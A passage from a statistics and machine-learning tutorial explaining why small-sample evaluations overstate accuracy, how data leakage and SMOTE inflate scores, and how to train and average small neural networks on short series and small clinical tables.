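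Using these forecasts to choose between models makes the winner's error look too low, just as tuning does for the clinic. The owner could choose a model on months 25 to 30 and measure its error on months 31 to 36, but that leaves only six forecasts for the test. For most shops, it makes more sense to pick one model and one baseline in advance and test them on all 12 forecasts.

Time order can matter for tables as well. Roth compared random and time-ordered splits on 14 tables with real dates, and random splits overstated the AUC by 0.023 on average. If the clinic collected data on its 40 patients over six years in which its treatment changed, it should test on the most recent patients.

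### Why small studies report high accuracy

Varoquaux's simulations give a rough guide to the error of cross-validated accuracy when the true value is around 75%. In them, 90% of the results fall within ±15 percentage points with 30 cases, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. A simple binomial calculation would give ±7 for 100 cases. The simulated errors are larger partly because the trained model also varies from sample to sample.

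Published accuracies tend to be too high, although errors in both directions should cancel out across many studies. The best evidence on the cause is *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021). A model trained and tested on its full set of brain scans, from 934 people with depression and 934 without, was 61% accurate. In an earlier competition on the same collection, 49 teams had reached 60% to 65%, while many small studies had reported 80% or more. Flint and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of every size from 4 to 150 and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% in samples of 20 people, and from 35% to 81% in samples of 100. The leave-one-out bias described above may partly explain the 10%, since the samples were balanced.

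They then varied the training and test sets separately. Models trained on 20 people and tested on 300 scored between 32% and 69%, so a small training set never produced an impressive result. One model trained on more than 1,200 people scored from 35% to 95% on test sets of 20, and reached 70% or more on 30% of them. The inflated scores came from small test sets. The two effects were unusually easy to separate because the model's simple rule took few examples to learn. A model that keeps improving with more data would also be less accurate with a small training set.

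Selective publication inflates the accuracy reported from small tests. If 100 clinics each tested a model with a true accuracy of 61% on 40 patients, about 16 would measure 70% or more, and those 16 would average 73%. If only those 16 published their results, the published average would be 12 points too high, even though no clinic had made a mistake.

Vabalas and colleagues reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism and found the pattern this would produce. The median study had 80 participants, and reported accuracy fell as sample size grew, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. Varoquaux saw a similar decline in brain-imaging studies and noted that it could also arise because large studies recruit more varied patients, who are harder to classify. Flint and colleagues drew all their samples from one population, so their experiment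 shows that small samples alone can produce high scores, but not how much of the decline in the literature is due to sample size.

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies published since 2020. Their median accuracy was 95.3%, although specialists diagnosing the disease in person are right only about 80% to 84% of the time. Only 20 studies tested their model on people from a different site or dataset. Pinto Neto and Pinho could compare accuracy on the original and outside data in ten cases, and it was lower on the outside data in eight.

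### Leakage

Luck and selective publication inflate scores even when each study is done properly. Scores are also inflated by leakage, an error in which information from the test data reaches the model during training or selection. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts cover only known cases and do not show how common leakage is. The table illustrates Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage with the shop and the clinic.

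| Type of leakage | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| No test set | The clinic reports the accuracy on the patients it trained on |
| Preparing training and test data together | It fills in missing blood pressures with the average of all 40 patients |
| Selecting variables on all the data | It picks the best five of 12 measurements using all 40 outcomes |
| Duplicates | One patient's record appears twice, once in each part |
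| Illegitimate predictors | It includes a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis |
| Temporal leakage | The owner trains on months 21 to 36 and tests on month 20 |
| Dependent cases | Repeat visits by one patient fall in both parts |
| Unrepresentative test set | The clinic leaves out borderline cases, which are the hardest |

How much leakage inflates accuracy depends on the kind of leak. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared clean and leaky versions of the same analysis on eight datasets of 150 to 6,366 rows, most of them much larger than the clinic's. Selecting variables before the split raised the AUC by 0.019 on average, and copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised it by 0.015. Scaling the predictors or filling in missing values before the split made almost no difference. The average blood pressure of all 40 patients is close to the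 average of the 32 used for training, and neither contains any information about outcomes.

Roth's results suggest that some of these effects are much larger in very small datasets. Roth cut 239 datasets down to various sizes. At 50 rows, choosing among models by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.115, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.137. At 2,000 rows, the increases were 0.053 and 0.059. Part of the gain from choosing among models is genuine, because Roth compared the chosen model with one picked at random, and some candidates were better than others. Scaling the data before splitting it added only 0.005, even at 50 rows.

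With 40 patients, the most dangerous mistake is creating synthetic cases before splitting the data, because people most want synthetic cases when they have little data. SMOTE makes a new case by picking a point between two similar patients with the same outcome. Suppose two patients with a yes outcome are 62 and 58 years old, with blood pressures of 150 and 142. SMOTE might add a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 146 and a yes outcome. If the clinic then splits the data, the 62-year-old can land in the test set while the synthetic patient stays in the training set. The model would then train on a near-copy of the test patient, labelled yes. A flexible model will correctly predict yes for the test patient even if age and blood pressure have nothing to do with the outcome.

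This can greatly inflate the score. Suppose all five predictors are noise, and the clinic adds one slightly altered copy of each patient before the split, making 80 rows. In random five-fold cross-validation, the other row from the same patient as a given test row is in the training data with probability 64/79, or 81%. A model that repeats the outcome of the most similar training row gets all of those test rows right and about half of the rest, so it scores about 90% even though the predictors carry no information about the outcome.

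*Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* reports that adding cases before splitting the data raised the AUC on a lung dataset by 0.14 when the added cases were plain copies and by 0.23 when they came from SMOTE. The bias was largest in small datasets and very small in very large ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, describes more than 20 studies that reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth. Their scores collapsed when other researchers split the data before adding cases. Of the 71 studies the review covers that propose new versions of SMOTE, 36 do not report whether they added cases only to the training data.

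It is safest to split the data first, then do everything else using only the training data, starting from scratch for each split. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) adds that in nested designs, a synthetic case must stay in the same inner fold as the patient it came from. Otherwise the inner loop chooses settings using contaminated scores, and the clinic gets a worse model even though the outer score is uncontaminated.

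With time series, test data can leak into training in less obvious ways. A centred 12-month moving average at month 24 uses sales up to month 30, so smoothing or seasonally adjusting the whole series before the test puts future sales into the model's inputs. Dividing all 36 months by the highest figure is harmless when sales are steady, but when they are growing it leaks the later peak into the training data. If the owner cuts the series into overlapping windows and shuffles them before splitting, the same months appear in both the training and test sets.

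### Conformal prediction intervals

So far the measurements concern average accuracy. The shop's owner also needs a range for next month's sales, and conformal prediction builds one from past forecast errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve. The basic version takes four steps:

1. Fit the model on part of the data.
2. Forecast m further cases, the calibration set, and record the absolute errors.
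3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (m+1) × 0.95, rounded up.
4. Add it to the new forecast, and subtract it, to get the 95% interval.

With 19 calibration cases, the position for a 95% interval is 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the largest error. If the new case is exchangeable with the 19 old ones, meaning that any ordering of the 20 is equally likely, its error has a one in 20 chance of being the largest. With 18 cases, the position is 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no nineteenth error, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. Under the same rule, a 90% interval requires at least nine cases and an 80% interval at least four.

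The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have drawn, and the true coverage for any one set can be higher or lower. When the interval uses the largest of 19 errors, the chance that its coverage is below c is c¹⁹, so there is a 38% chance that it is below 95% and a 5% chance that it is below about 85%. With 99 calibration cases, there is a 5% chance that the coverage is below 91%.

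The shop cannot meet the minimum for a 95% interval with a seasonal model. Starting from 24 months, rolling-origin evaluation yields 12 one-month errors, and the largest gives a 90% interval. Starting from 12 months yields 24 errors, enough for 95%, but only for a baseline such as the seasonal naive forecast. Exchangeability is also doubtful for a time series. The early errors overstate future errors because they come from models trained on less data, while a change in the shop's market would make future errors larger than past ones. A 95% interval from 12 errors requires assuming a shape for their distribution, and 12 errors are very little evidence of how often a really bad month occurs.

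For the clinic's yes/no outcome, the method produces a set of answers instead of a range: yes, no, or both. "Both" means that the model cannot rule out either answer at the chosen level. Using 19 patients for calibration leaves the clinic 21 for training. However, the 95% applies to all patients together, so a model could reach it by being right about nearly every patient with a no and wrong about many with a yes. A separate guarantee for each group takes 19 calibration patients with a yes and 19 with a no, which would leave two for training.

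## How neural networks fail on small samples

To train a neural network on the shop's sales, the owner cuts the series into examples. Each example has 12 consecutive months as inputs and the following month as the target. The first uses months 1 to 12 to predict month 13, the second uses months 2 to 13 to predict month 14, and so on up to month 36. This gives 24 examples, and consecutive examples share 11 of their 12 inputs. In a rolling-origin test that starts at month 24, the first network would have only 12 examples.

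A network with 8 hidden units has 12 × 8 = 96 weights between inputs and hidden units, 8 constants for the hidden units, 8 output weights and one output constant. That makes 113 weights, or almost five per example. With the clinic's five predictors, a network with 8 hidden units has 57 weights for 40 patients.

### Fitting the noise

With 113 weights and 24 examples, training can usually push the training error close to zero. Suppose a burst water main closed the shop for part of month 20. Nothing in months 8 to 19 predicts this, but training reduces the error by adjusting the weights until those 12 inputs produce the low figure. Month 20 is also an input for months 21 to 32, so the closure distorts 13 of the 24 examples.

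The usual sign of overfitting is a training error far below the error on new months. The owner can also compare the training error with the noise. The shop's sales differ from those of the same month a year earlier by 50 units on average. Each difference contains the noise of two months, so if the seasonal pattern is stable and the noise is independent and roughly bell-shaped, the noise in one month averages 50/√2 ≈ 35 units. A network that misses its training months by only 5 units has reproduced most of the noise.

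A close fit to past data is a poor guide to forecast accuracy. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series. The standard network fitted the past better than ARIMA did, with a scaled squared error of 2.11 against 2.59. But its one-month-ahead forecasts had a symmetric percentage error of 8.39%, against 7.19% for ARIMA. This measure divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. A network built from radial basis functions, which respond only to inputs near a centre, had the closest fit of all 18 methods, with a scaled squared error of 1.66, but its forecast error was 9.57%. An information criterion limited the size of the ARIMA models, but the networks had no comparable rule for when to stop training.

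### Different answers from different seeds

When a neural network has more weights than training examples, many sets of weights fit the examples equally well. The random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the computer's other random draws, determines which set training reaches. Networks trained with different seeds make similar predictions on the training data but can make very different predictions for a new patient or month.

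Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much a network's predictions vary with its random seed. They used simulated data with 500 training cases and five predictors, as many predictors as the clinic has, and trained each network 100 times on the same data with different seeds. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of predicted risks spanned about 11 percentage points for a network with one hidden layer and 14 for one with two. Overall accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so it did not reveal this instability. Logistic regression, fitted with a standard deterministic algorithm, gave the same predictions every time.

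Miller and Blume's figures put the effect of the seed at just over a quarter of the effect of resampling the training data, though they call the two comparable. With 500 new cases for each run, the spans were 39 and 49 points for the networks and 26 for logistic regression. The squares of independent spreads add, so removing the seed's contribution completely would narrow the 49-point span only to about 47. Averaging over many seeds takes little compute, but most of the instability comes from the sample. This fits a result from Makridakis and colleagues, who trained 100 networks per series and found that combining their forecasts gave negligible gains in accuracy.

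In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks 50 times at each of nine sample sizes from 10 to 2,000 and scored the forecasts with a measure of error for predicted distributions. On electricity-use data from the city of Tetouan, with 20 training cases, the error of a single run typically differed from the 50-run average by 77%, and almost no run came within 10% of that average. Ensembles of five networks were no steadier. A network with dropout, which randomly switches off units, never varied by more than about 18% on the same data. Each run changed both the sample and the random seed, so these figures show their combined effect.

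Averages over many series can also hide a network's sensitivity to its random seed. *Echo state networks* keep their random hidden weights and train only the output layer. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that their overall accuracy on monthly and quarterly series was reasonably robust to the seed, but that forecasts for individual series changed and a few seeds produced large errors. The shop's owner has only one series, and can test for this by training the same network with, say, 20 seeds and looking at the range of forecasts for a single month. If the forecasts for next December range from 400 to 600 units, a forecast from one seed is arbitrary.

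### Stopping and tuning on a handful of examples

Early stopping is a common way to avoid fitting noise. The forecaster holds back some examples, the validation set, and ends training when the error on them stops falling. If the shop holds back a fifth of its 24 examples, the validation set covers about five months. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average absolute error over five months has a standard error of 34% of its value, so the point where validation error is lowest depends largely on chance. Holding back the last five months also leaves only one December among the training targets.

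A validation set is needed to decide when to stop training, because no default number of steps suits every series. Makridakis and colleagues point out that a network may start to overfit after a few iterations on one series and after many hundreds on another. *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) describes validation error that falls, rises and then sometimes falls again as training continues, so stopping at the first rise can leave a network undertrained.

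Tuning has the same weakness. Four network sizes, three penalties and three learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) make 36 combinations, and the owner would have to rank them all on the same five months. If the winner changes when the owner moves the validation months slightly or changes the random seed, the ranking is unreliable. Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate of how well such a procedure performs but does not improve its choices. *TabICLv2* (2026), which includes a benchmark with only 16 rows for training and validation together, used default settings for every method to avoid this problem.

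Some comparisons of neural networks with other methods tune the settings on more data than someone with a small sample would have. Xu, Kinfu and colleagues (2021), in *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests*, trained networks and random forests on subsets with as few as five cases per class, but used settings they had tuned on the full datasets, which had at least 500 rows. The networks trained on small subsets therefore benefited from information that those subsets did not contain.

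### The error peak near the number of observations

As a model grows, its error on new data typically falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then may fall again. This pattern, called double descent, means that a larger network is not always worse. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to three decades before its recent rediscovery and notes that linear models show it too.

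Linear regression shows the mechanism. With as many weights as observations, exactly one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and those weights have to reproduce all the noise, so they can become enormous. With many more weights, many sets fit perfectly, and the algorithm can choose the one with the smallest weights. For n observations and p independent predictors that follow a bell curve, the extra error from estimation is

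σ² × p/(n−p−1) when p < n−1, and σ² × n/(p−n−1) when p > n+1

This is the exact version of the approximation σ² × p/n used earlier. Past the threshold, choosing the smallest weights also reduces accuracy. If the signal is spread evenly over the predictors, the model misses a fraction 1 − n/p of it. The table shows both effects for 24 observations.

| Predictors | Extra error from noise | Share of the signal missed |
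|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28σ² | 0% |
| 12 | 1.1σ² | 0% |
| 20 | 6.7σ² | 0% |
| 24 | unlimited | 0% |
| 30 | 4.8σ² | 20% |
| 48 | 1.0σ² | 50% |
| 113 | 0.27σ² | 79% |

The model with 113 predictors suffers no more from noise than the one with five, but only because it always predicts close to the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that, in general, as such a model grows, its error approaches that of a forecast that ignores the predictors. On a very small dataset, the second descent may therefore only bring the error back down to that baseline. A large network can do better if its structure suits the data, because the signal is then not spread evenly over all its weights.

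The number of weights gives a first guess at where a network's peak would lie. With 12 inputs, the shop's network has 15 weights with one hidden unit and 29 with two, so its 24 examples fall between them. The clinic's 40 patients fall between five hidden units (36 weights) and six (43 weights). But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) warns that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models, and that early stopping can remove the peak. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) cites work showing that noisier outcomes make the peak higher, which is a problem for noisy data such as sales figures. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes the theory as rigorous for linear and similar models but still incomplete for deep networks.

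Experiments near this size have had mixed results. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), networks with one hidden layer were trained to classify handwritten digits from as few as 100 images. At most ten hidden units were needed to fit the training images perfectly, and the error on new images fell as the networks grew beyond that size. Each image has hundreds of pixels, so even these small networks had far more weights than training examples.

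Zhan and colleagues found that error sometimes rose with more data. On the Tetouan data, the average error of a single network was 1.12 with 10 cases, 1.47 with 30 and 1.45 with 50, and fell to 0.62 only at 200. Their networks had thousands of weights, so comparing the number of weights with the number of cases would not predict a peak at 30 to 50 cases. They suggest that double descent may contribute, but their experiments point mainly to the training objective. The networks also estimated the uncertainty of each prediction, and when that estimate was too high, the standard objective barely corrected the prediction. A modified objective removed most of the irregular rise in error, and tests on four datasets with yes/no outcomes showed no such peaks.

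Warning signs for the shop would be very large weights, forecasts far outside the range of past sales, and errors that grow when the owner adds a few months of data. Twelve test forecasts are too few to trace the whole curve.

### Trends

Suppose the shop's sales had grown steadily from 100 units in month 1 to 275 in month 36. The owner scales them to run from 0 to 1, as is usual for networks. If growth continues, month 48 will be at about 1.34, above anything in the training data. The usual S-shaped hidden units flatten out for large inputs, so the forecasts tend to level off even though sales keep growing. To forecast a year ahead, the network also uses its own forecasts as inputs, so each shortfall lowers the next forecast. The problem shows up as a run of errors in the same direction that grow with the horizon.

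If the output unit also has an S-shaped activation function, the network cannot forecast above a fixed maximum. Makridakis and colleagues therefore used a linear output unit, and they also tried removing the trend before training. Subtracting a linear trend lowered the network's one-month-ahead MASE from 0.67 to 0.65 but increased its percentage error. Modelling month-to-month changes instead raised the MASE to 0.86. Their series had at least 81 months of data, and a trend estimated from 36 months would be less reliable.

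Current software has not eliminated the problem. *4Cast Lab* (2026) presents an open-source machine-learning application and tests it on 59 monthly series. Its developers acknowledge that, with default settings, it cannot replace a specialised forecasting library for series with a trend.

### Seasons from two or three cycles

The shop has three years of data, but the first year supplies only inputs, so each calendar month is a target just twice. To forecast December, the network has to learn from those two examples that the figure from 12 months earlier matters more than the other 11. With 24 examples, the correlation between an irrelevant input and the target has a standard error of about 0.2, and the strongest of 11 irrelevant inputs would reach about 0.4 on average by chance, so the network could easily learn a false dependence on, for example, sales seven months earlier.

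Even when a network learns to use the right input, it can repeat one-off events. The burst water main caused a dip in month 20, so a network that relies on the value from 12 months earlier will forecast another in month 32. Seasonal naive makes the same mistake, but without estimating 113 weights. The owner should therefore check whether the network beats seasonal naive on the same months, and whether its seasonal pattern stays similar when one year is left out.

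In the 2018 comparison, even six or more seasonal cycles were too few for the networks to learn the seasonal pattern well. Removing the pattern before training cut the network's MASE from 0.67 to 0.57, more than any other single adjustment. This would have made little difference if the networks had learned the pattern well by themselves.

### The M3 comparison and the reply

The 2018 study used 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition, a collection of 3,003 mostly business and economic series from 2000. Each had 81 to 126 months of data, so even the shortest was more than twice as long as the shop's. For each series, Makridakis and colleagues held back the last 18 months, trained a separate model on the rest, and scored its forecasts. The table shows the average MASE of some of the methods after preprocessing.

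| Method | 1 month ahead | Average, 1 to 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Exponential smoothing, chosen automatically | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Network with Bayesian regularisation | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Standard network | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Last value, adjusted for season | 0.56 | 1.05 |

The networks barely beat the simple baseline one month ahead, and the LSTM, a more elaborate design that stores information over time, scored 0.72. Over longer horizons the better networks came close to exponential smoothing, which the study's blunt conclusion obscures. The largest standard networks had five inputs, 11 hidden units and 78 weights, about as many weights as the shortest series had examples. Under double descent, test error would peak at about this size, though the study did not test for it.

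Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, replied that the ranking of statistical and machine-learning methods depends on the length of the series. They took 90 series of 1,000 observations, trained five methods of each kind on the first 18 observations, forecast the next value, then added the observed value to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series. Statistical methods ranked better up to about 144 observations, the length of the longest series in the M3 data, and machine learning overtook them as the series grew. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, machine learning caught up with the statistical methods but did not overtake them.

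Cerqueira and colleagues tested no neural networks, although their reply is often read as a defence of them. Their machine-learning methods included random forests and penalised regression. They also smoothed the ranks over 50 observations, which blurs the differences between methods on a series as short as the shop's. Both studies support using a statistical method for the owner's 36 months of data.

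*Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) returned to the same series and reached a different conclusion by training each network on all of them together. An ensemble of 200 networks had an average percentage error of 10.41, against 10.97 for a combination of ARIMA and exponential smoothing. The gain came from longer horizons, as the ensemble was 8.1% worse one month ahead and 8.4% better 18 months ahead. None of the four network types beat exponential smoothing on its own, even with 50 copies averaged. Tuning took about 7,300 hours of computing. The ensemble also won by 7.3% on the competition's yearly series, which are much shorter. Networks can therefore forecast short series well when they learn from many others, which a later section covers, but this result does not show that a network trained on 36 months alone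 can.

### Large networks that did not collapse

The strongest case for using neural networks on small tables comes from Olson, Wyner and Berk's 2018 paper, *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*. They trained networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units on 116 public datasets, using the same untuned settings for all of them. The networks averaged 155 weights per training case and fitted most training sets perfectly. Their accuracy did not collapse, so perfect fitting does not always ruin accuracy on new data.

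Random forests beat neural networks on 72 of the 116 datasets, but their average lead across all the datasets was only 2.4 percentage points. With dropout, the gap fell to 1.5 points. On one dataset, an artificial logic puzzle, the network was right 90.3% of the time. The forest was right 62.9% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the more common class.

Olson and colleagues explain this by treating a network as an ensemble of smaller networks. A random forest averages many trees that each fit the training data almost perfectly but make different mistakes on new cases, so the mistakes partly cancel. A network's final output is a weighted sum over its last hidden layer, and that sum can be split into smaller sums. The researchers used linear programming to search for a split into sub-networks that each use half of the units and fit all the training data.

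In a simulated example, 400 points were labelled by whether they lay inside a circle, with some labels wrong. The network split into eight sub-networks, which were 79% to 82% accurate. The whole network was 85% accurate, one percentage point better than a random forest. The sub-networks' errors had an average correlation of 0.6. Averaging eight equally variable predictions with that correlation gives a variance about 35% lower than that of a single prediction. On this account, extra layers and units can smooth the forecast instead of fitting more noise.

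NIPS published the reviews of *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (2018), and the reviewers had doubts. One called the absence of a collapse a "rather weak finding", since the networks were still significantly less accurate than the random forests. This reviewer also thought that both models had badly overfitted the circle example, where the best possible accuracy was about 90%. The reviewer objected that the method requires every sub-network to fit the training data perfectly, which would work badly on some datasets, and that nobody had shown that less correlated sub-networks go with better accuracy. Another reviewer doubted that the paper explained why networks work, but accepted that a suitably designed network need not overfit small datasets.

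The results are also weaker evidence for a clinic than the title suggests. The median dataset had 601 cases, and three quarters had more than 200. The smallest had ten, but the paper's averages do not show how the networks did on the smallest datasets. Olson and colleagues searched for sub-networks in real data only when a dataset had at least 500 cases. The same design would give the clinic a network with about 91,600 weights for 40 patients.

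Accuracy also measures only whether a prediction falls on the right side of 50%. A network trained until it fits every patient perfectly tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so it could badly mislead a doctor who needs to tell a 60% risk from a 95% risk, even if its accuracy looks acceptable. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, forests gave better-calibrated probabilities than networks at small sample sizes, meaning their predicted risks were closer to the observed frequencies.

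## Training a small network when one is needed

If the clinic's doctors know that a drug helps younger patients and harms older ones, they can add that interaction to a logistic regression at the cost of one parameter. A network makes more sense when they suspect bends or interactions but cannot say which. In that case the forecaster should

1. cut the inputs to the two or three most plausible;
2. remove trend and season, or let the network predict only the errors of a simple model;
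3. use one hidden layer with two or three units;
4. penalise large weights, and add dropout if the network is wide;
5. train at least 16 networks from different seeds and average their predictions;
6. test the whole procedure against the simple model, with nested cross-validation for a table or a rolling origin for a series.

### Fewer inputs and an easier task

Every input adds one weight per hidden unit. The shop's owner should therefore prefer the nine-weight network described earlier to the one with 113 weights. The smaller network's only inputs are last month's sales and sales a year ago.

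Pasini (2015), in *Artificial neural networks for small dataset analysis*, recommends ranking inputs by their correlation with the outcome and also by the correlation ratio, which can pick up curved relationships. To calculate the ratio, the forecaster sorts the cases into classes by the input's value, finds the share of the outcome's variance that the class averages explain, and takes the square root. The ratio is a weak guide in a sample this small. With 40 patients in five classes, an input unrelated to the outcome has a ratio of about 0.3 by chance, so the clinic would do better to choose inputs on medical grounds. If it does use the data to choose them, it has to repeat the selection inside every cross-validation fold.

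Pasini also warns against inputs that carry nearly the same information. Pasini and Langone (2010) predicted Alpine precipitation from indices of atmospheric circulation in *Attribution of Precipitation Changes on a Regional Scale by Neural Network Modeling*. Two of the indices were strongly correlated with each other, and networks that included both did badly.

Some tables, such as soil spectra with 2,000 wavelengths, have far more inputs than cases. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the inputs with a few weighted sums that capture most of their variation. Partial least squares instead picks the sums that vary most closely with the outcome. In *From field-scale to large-scale spectral libraries*, Barkov, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) found that partial least squares improved every type of model they tried. Because the method uses the outcomes, fitting it before splitting the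 data causes a serious leak of test data into training.

Removing trend and season before training also leaves the network less to learn. Removing the season was the most useful single adjustment in Makridakis and colleagues' comparison, and Pasini advises subtracting known cycles before training. The owner can also train the network to predict the errors of a simple forecast, then add its prediction to that forecast. A heavily penalised network that predicts sales directly falls back to the overall average and misses the effect of Christmas. If it instead predicts the errors of the seasonal naive forecast, its corrections shrink towards zero, so the result is roughly the seasonal naive forecast.

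The errors used to train the network have to come from forecasts of data the simple model was not fitted to. Suppose the simple model is a set of 12 monthly averages, each based on three observations, and the noise has variance σ². The errors on those 36 months have a variance of (2/3)σ², but the errors on a new year have a variance of (4/3)σ². A network trained on the errors from the 36 months would learn from errors that are much too small. The seasonal naive forecast avoids this problem because it has no parameters to estimate.

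### Size, weight penalties and dropout

Pasini's rule is to have at least ten cases per weight. The clinic's 40 patients would then support four weights, enough for a network with one input and one hidden unit. Published networks are usually larger. Pasini and Langone used up to 21 weights for 49 yearly observations and relied on early stopping to limit overfitting. A reasonable compromise for the clinic is a network with three inputs and two hidden units, which has 11 weights, trained with a penalty.

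The penalty is the one from ridge regression, and for a numeric outcome it is added to the sum of squared errors. A natural starting value for its strength, λ, is the variance of the noise divided by the variance the forecaster expects the weights to have. If the forecaster scales the data to a variance of 1, thinks half of that is noise and expects the weights to have a variance of about 1, λ is 0.5. If the software averages the squared errors over 24 examples, the equivalent λ is 0.5/24, or about 0.02. With a penalty of this strength, the forecaster can train until the objective stops falling and does not need a validation set.

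Weight decay, as implemented in software for large networks, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and its usual values can have almost no effect on small data. Barkov and colleagues searched settings from 0.000001 to 0.01 in their soil benchmark, described below. With about 33 training cases, even the strongest setting, combined with the highest learning rate and the smallest batches, would shrink a weight that training did not otherwise change by only about 10% over a full run. Early stopping, dropout and averaging probably provided most of the regularisation.

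Barkov and colleagues used dropout rates of up to 30% in layers that mostly had 64 or more units. In a network with three hidden units, a 30% rate would leave all three active in only about a third of training steps, so a penalty is the better choice.

### Averaging over seeds and validation splits

The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the individual networks minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose four networks forecast 400, 480, 520 and 600 units for December, and actual sales are 510. Their average squared error is 5,300 and the variance of their forecasts is 5,200, so the squared error of the average forecast, 500, is 100. Because variance is never negative, averaging never does worse than the networks' average squared error, but it can do worse than the best network, which nobody can reliably identify beforehand. If sales were 650, the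 average forecast would miss by 150 and the network that forecast 600 would miss by 50.

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the networks' errors are. If M predictions each have variance v, and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v × (ρ + (1−ρ)/M)

| Networks averaged | Variance left, ρ = 0.3 | Variance left, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 44% | 84% |
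| 16 | 34% | 81% |
| 64 | 31% | 80% |

Averaging 16 networks reduces the standard deviation by 41% when the correlation between networks is 0.3, but by only 10% when it is 0.8. Adding more networks cannot bring the variance below the correlation times the variance of a single network, because all of them learn from the same few observations.

Averaging networks that use early stopping is valuable even when the correlation between them is 0.8. Each network holds out part of the data, typically a fifth, as a validation set. Suppose each network estimates an average from a random 80% of the cases. Its estimate has 25% more variance than one from all the cases. Any two networks share about 80% of their cases, so the correlation between their estimates is 0.8. Averaging 16 networks reduces the variance to 1.25 × 0.81, or about 1.02 times that of an estimate from all the cases. This removes nearly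 all the extra variance caused by holding out validation sets. A network's estimate is more complicated than an average, but the same reasoning applies approximately.

Barkov and colleagues used this design because their datasets were small. They trained 16 networks, each with different starting weights and a different 20% of the training data held back to decide when to stop. If the clinic trains on 32 patients, each network learns from about 26, with the other six held back, and each patient helps train about 13 of the 16 networks. When the researchers varied the ensemble from one to 64 networks, the gains shrank quickly after about 16 and levelled off after about 32.

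In the shop, each member should hold back a different run of consecutive months, not single months scattered through the series.

Studies disagree on how much of a network's variance comes from the random seed, the part that averaging over seeds can remove. Miller and Blume's results imply a correlation of about 0.92 between networks trained on the same 500 cases, so averaging would hardly help. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found the reverse for image classifiers trained on 2,500 images, where drawing a new sample contributed only about a fifth as much uncertainty as changing the seed. Averaging helps less when data are plentiful. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), averaging five networks on a large insurance dataset lowered the error by about 0.1%. Extra runs of a tiny network take seconds, so the owner can average without settling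 the question. But close agreement among 16 networks does not show that the forecast is accurate, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

Shaikhina and Khovanova (2017), in *Handling limited datasets with neural networks in medical applications*, argue for picking one good network instead of averaging many. They trained 2,000 networks to predict the strength of concrete from 56 samples, and only 762 gave acceptable predictions. They chose the network with the best validation score, after excluding any that did better on validation than on training data. On 300 new samples, its predictions had a correlation of 0.865 with the true strength, against 0.81 for the average of all 2,000. The gap is probably too large to be test noise, but it comes from one dataset and one draw of 56 samples. The average also included the failed networks. A fairer test of averaging would drop the networks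 that cannot fit even their training data, or take the median forecast.

Their other comparison, which used 35 bone samples, gives much weaker evidence because the test set had only seven samples. The chosen network had a correlation of 0.983 and the ensemble 0.882, but the 95% interval around the ensemble's figure runs from about 0.38 to 0.98.

As a check, Shaikhina and Khovanova also trained thousands of networks on artificial bone data in which the inputs had no relation to the outcome, and the best still reached a correlation of 0.87. Any forecaster can run a similar check, which for the clinic means shuffling its outcomes and repeating the whole procedure. If the real score is not clearly above the shuffled scores, there is no good evidence that the network learned a real relationship.

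### Pasini's leave-one-out scheme

Pasini's scheme combines small networks, early stopping and averaging for tables of a few dozen cases. For the clinic, it works as follows:

1. Set one patient aside as the test case.
2. Draw a random validation set from the other 39.
3. Train a small network on the rest, and stop when the validation error starts to rise.
4. Predict the patient set aside.
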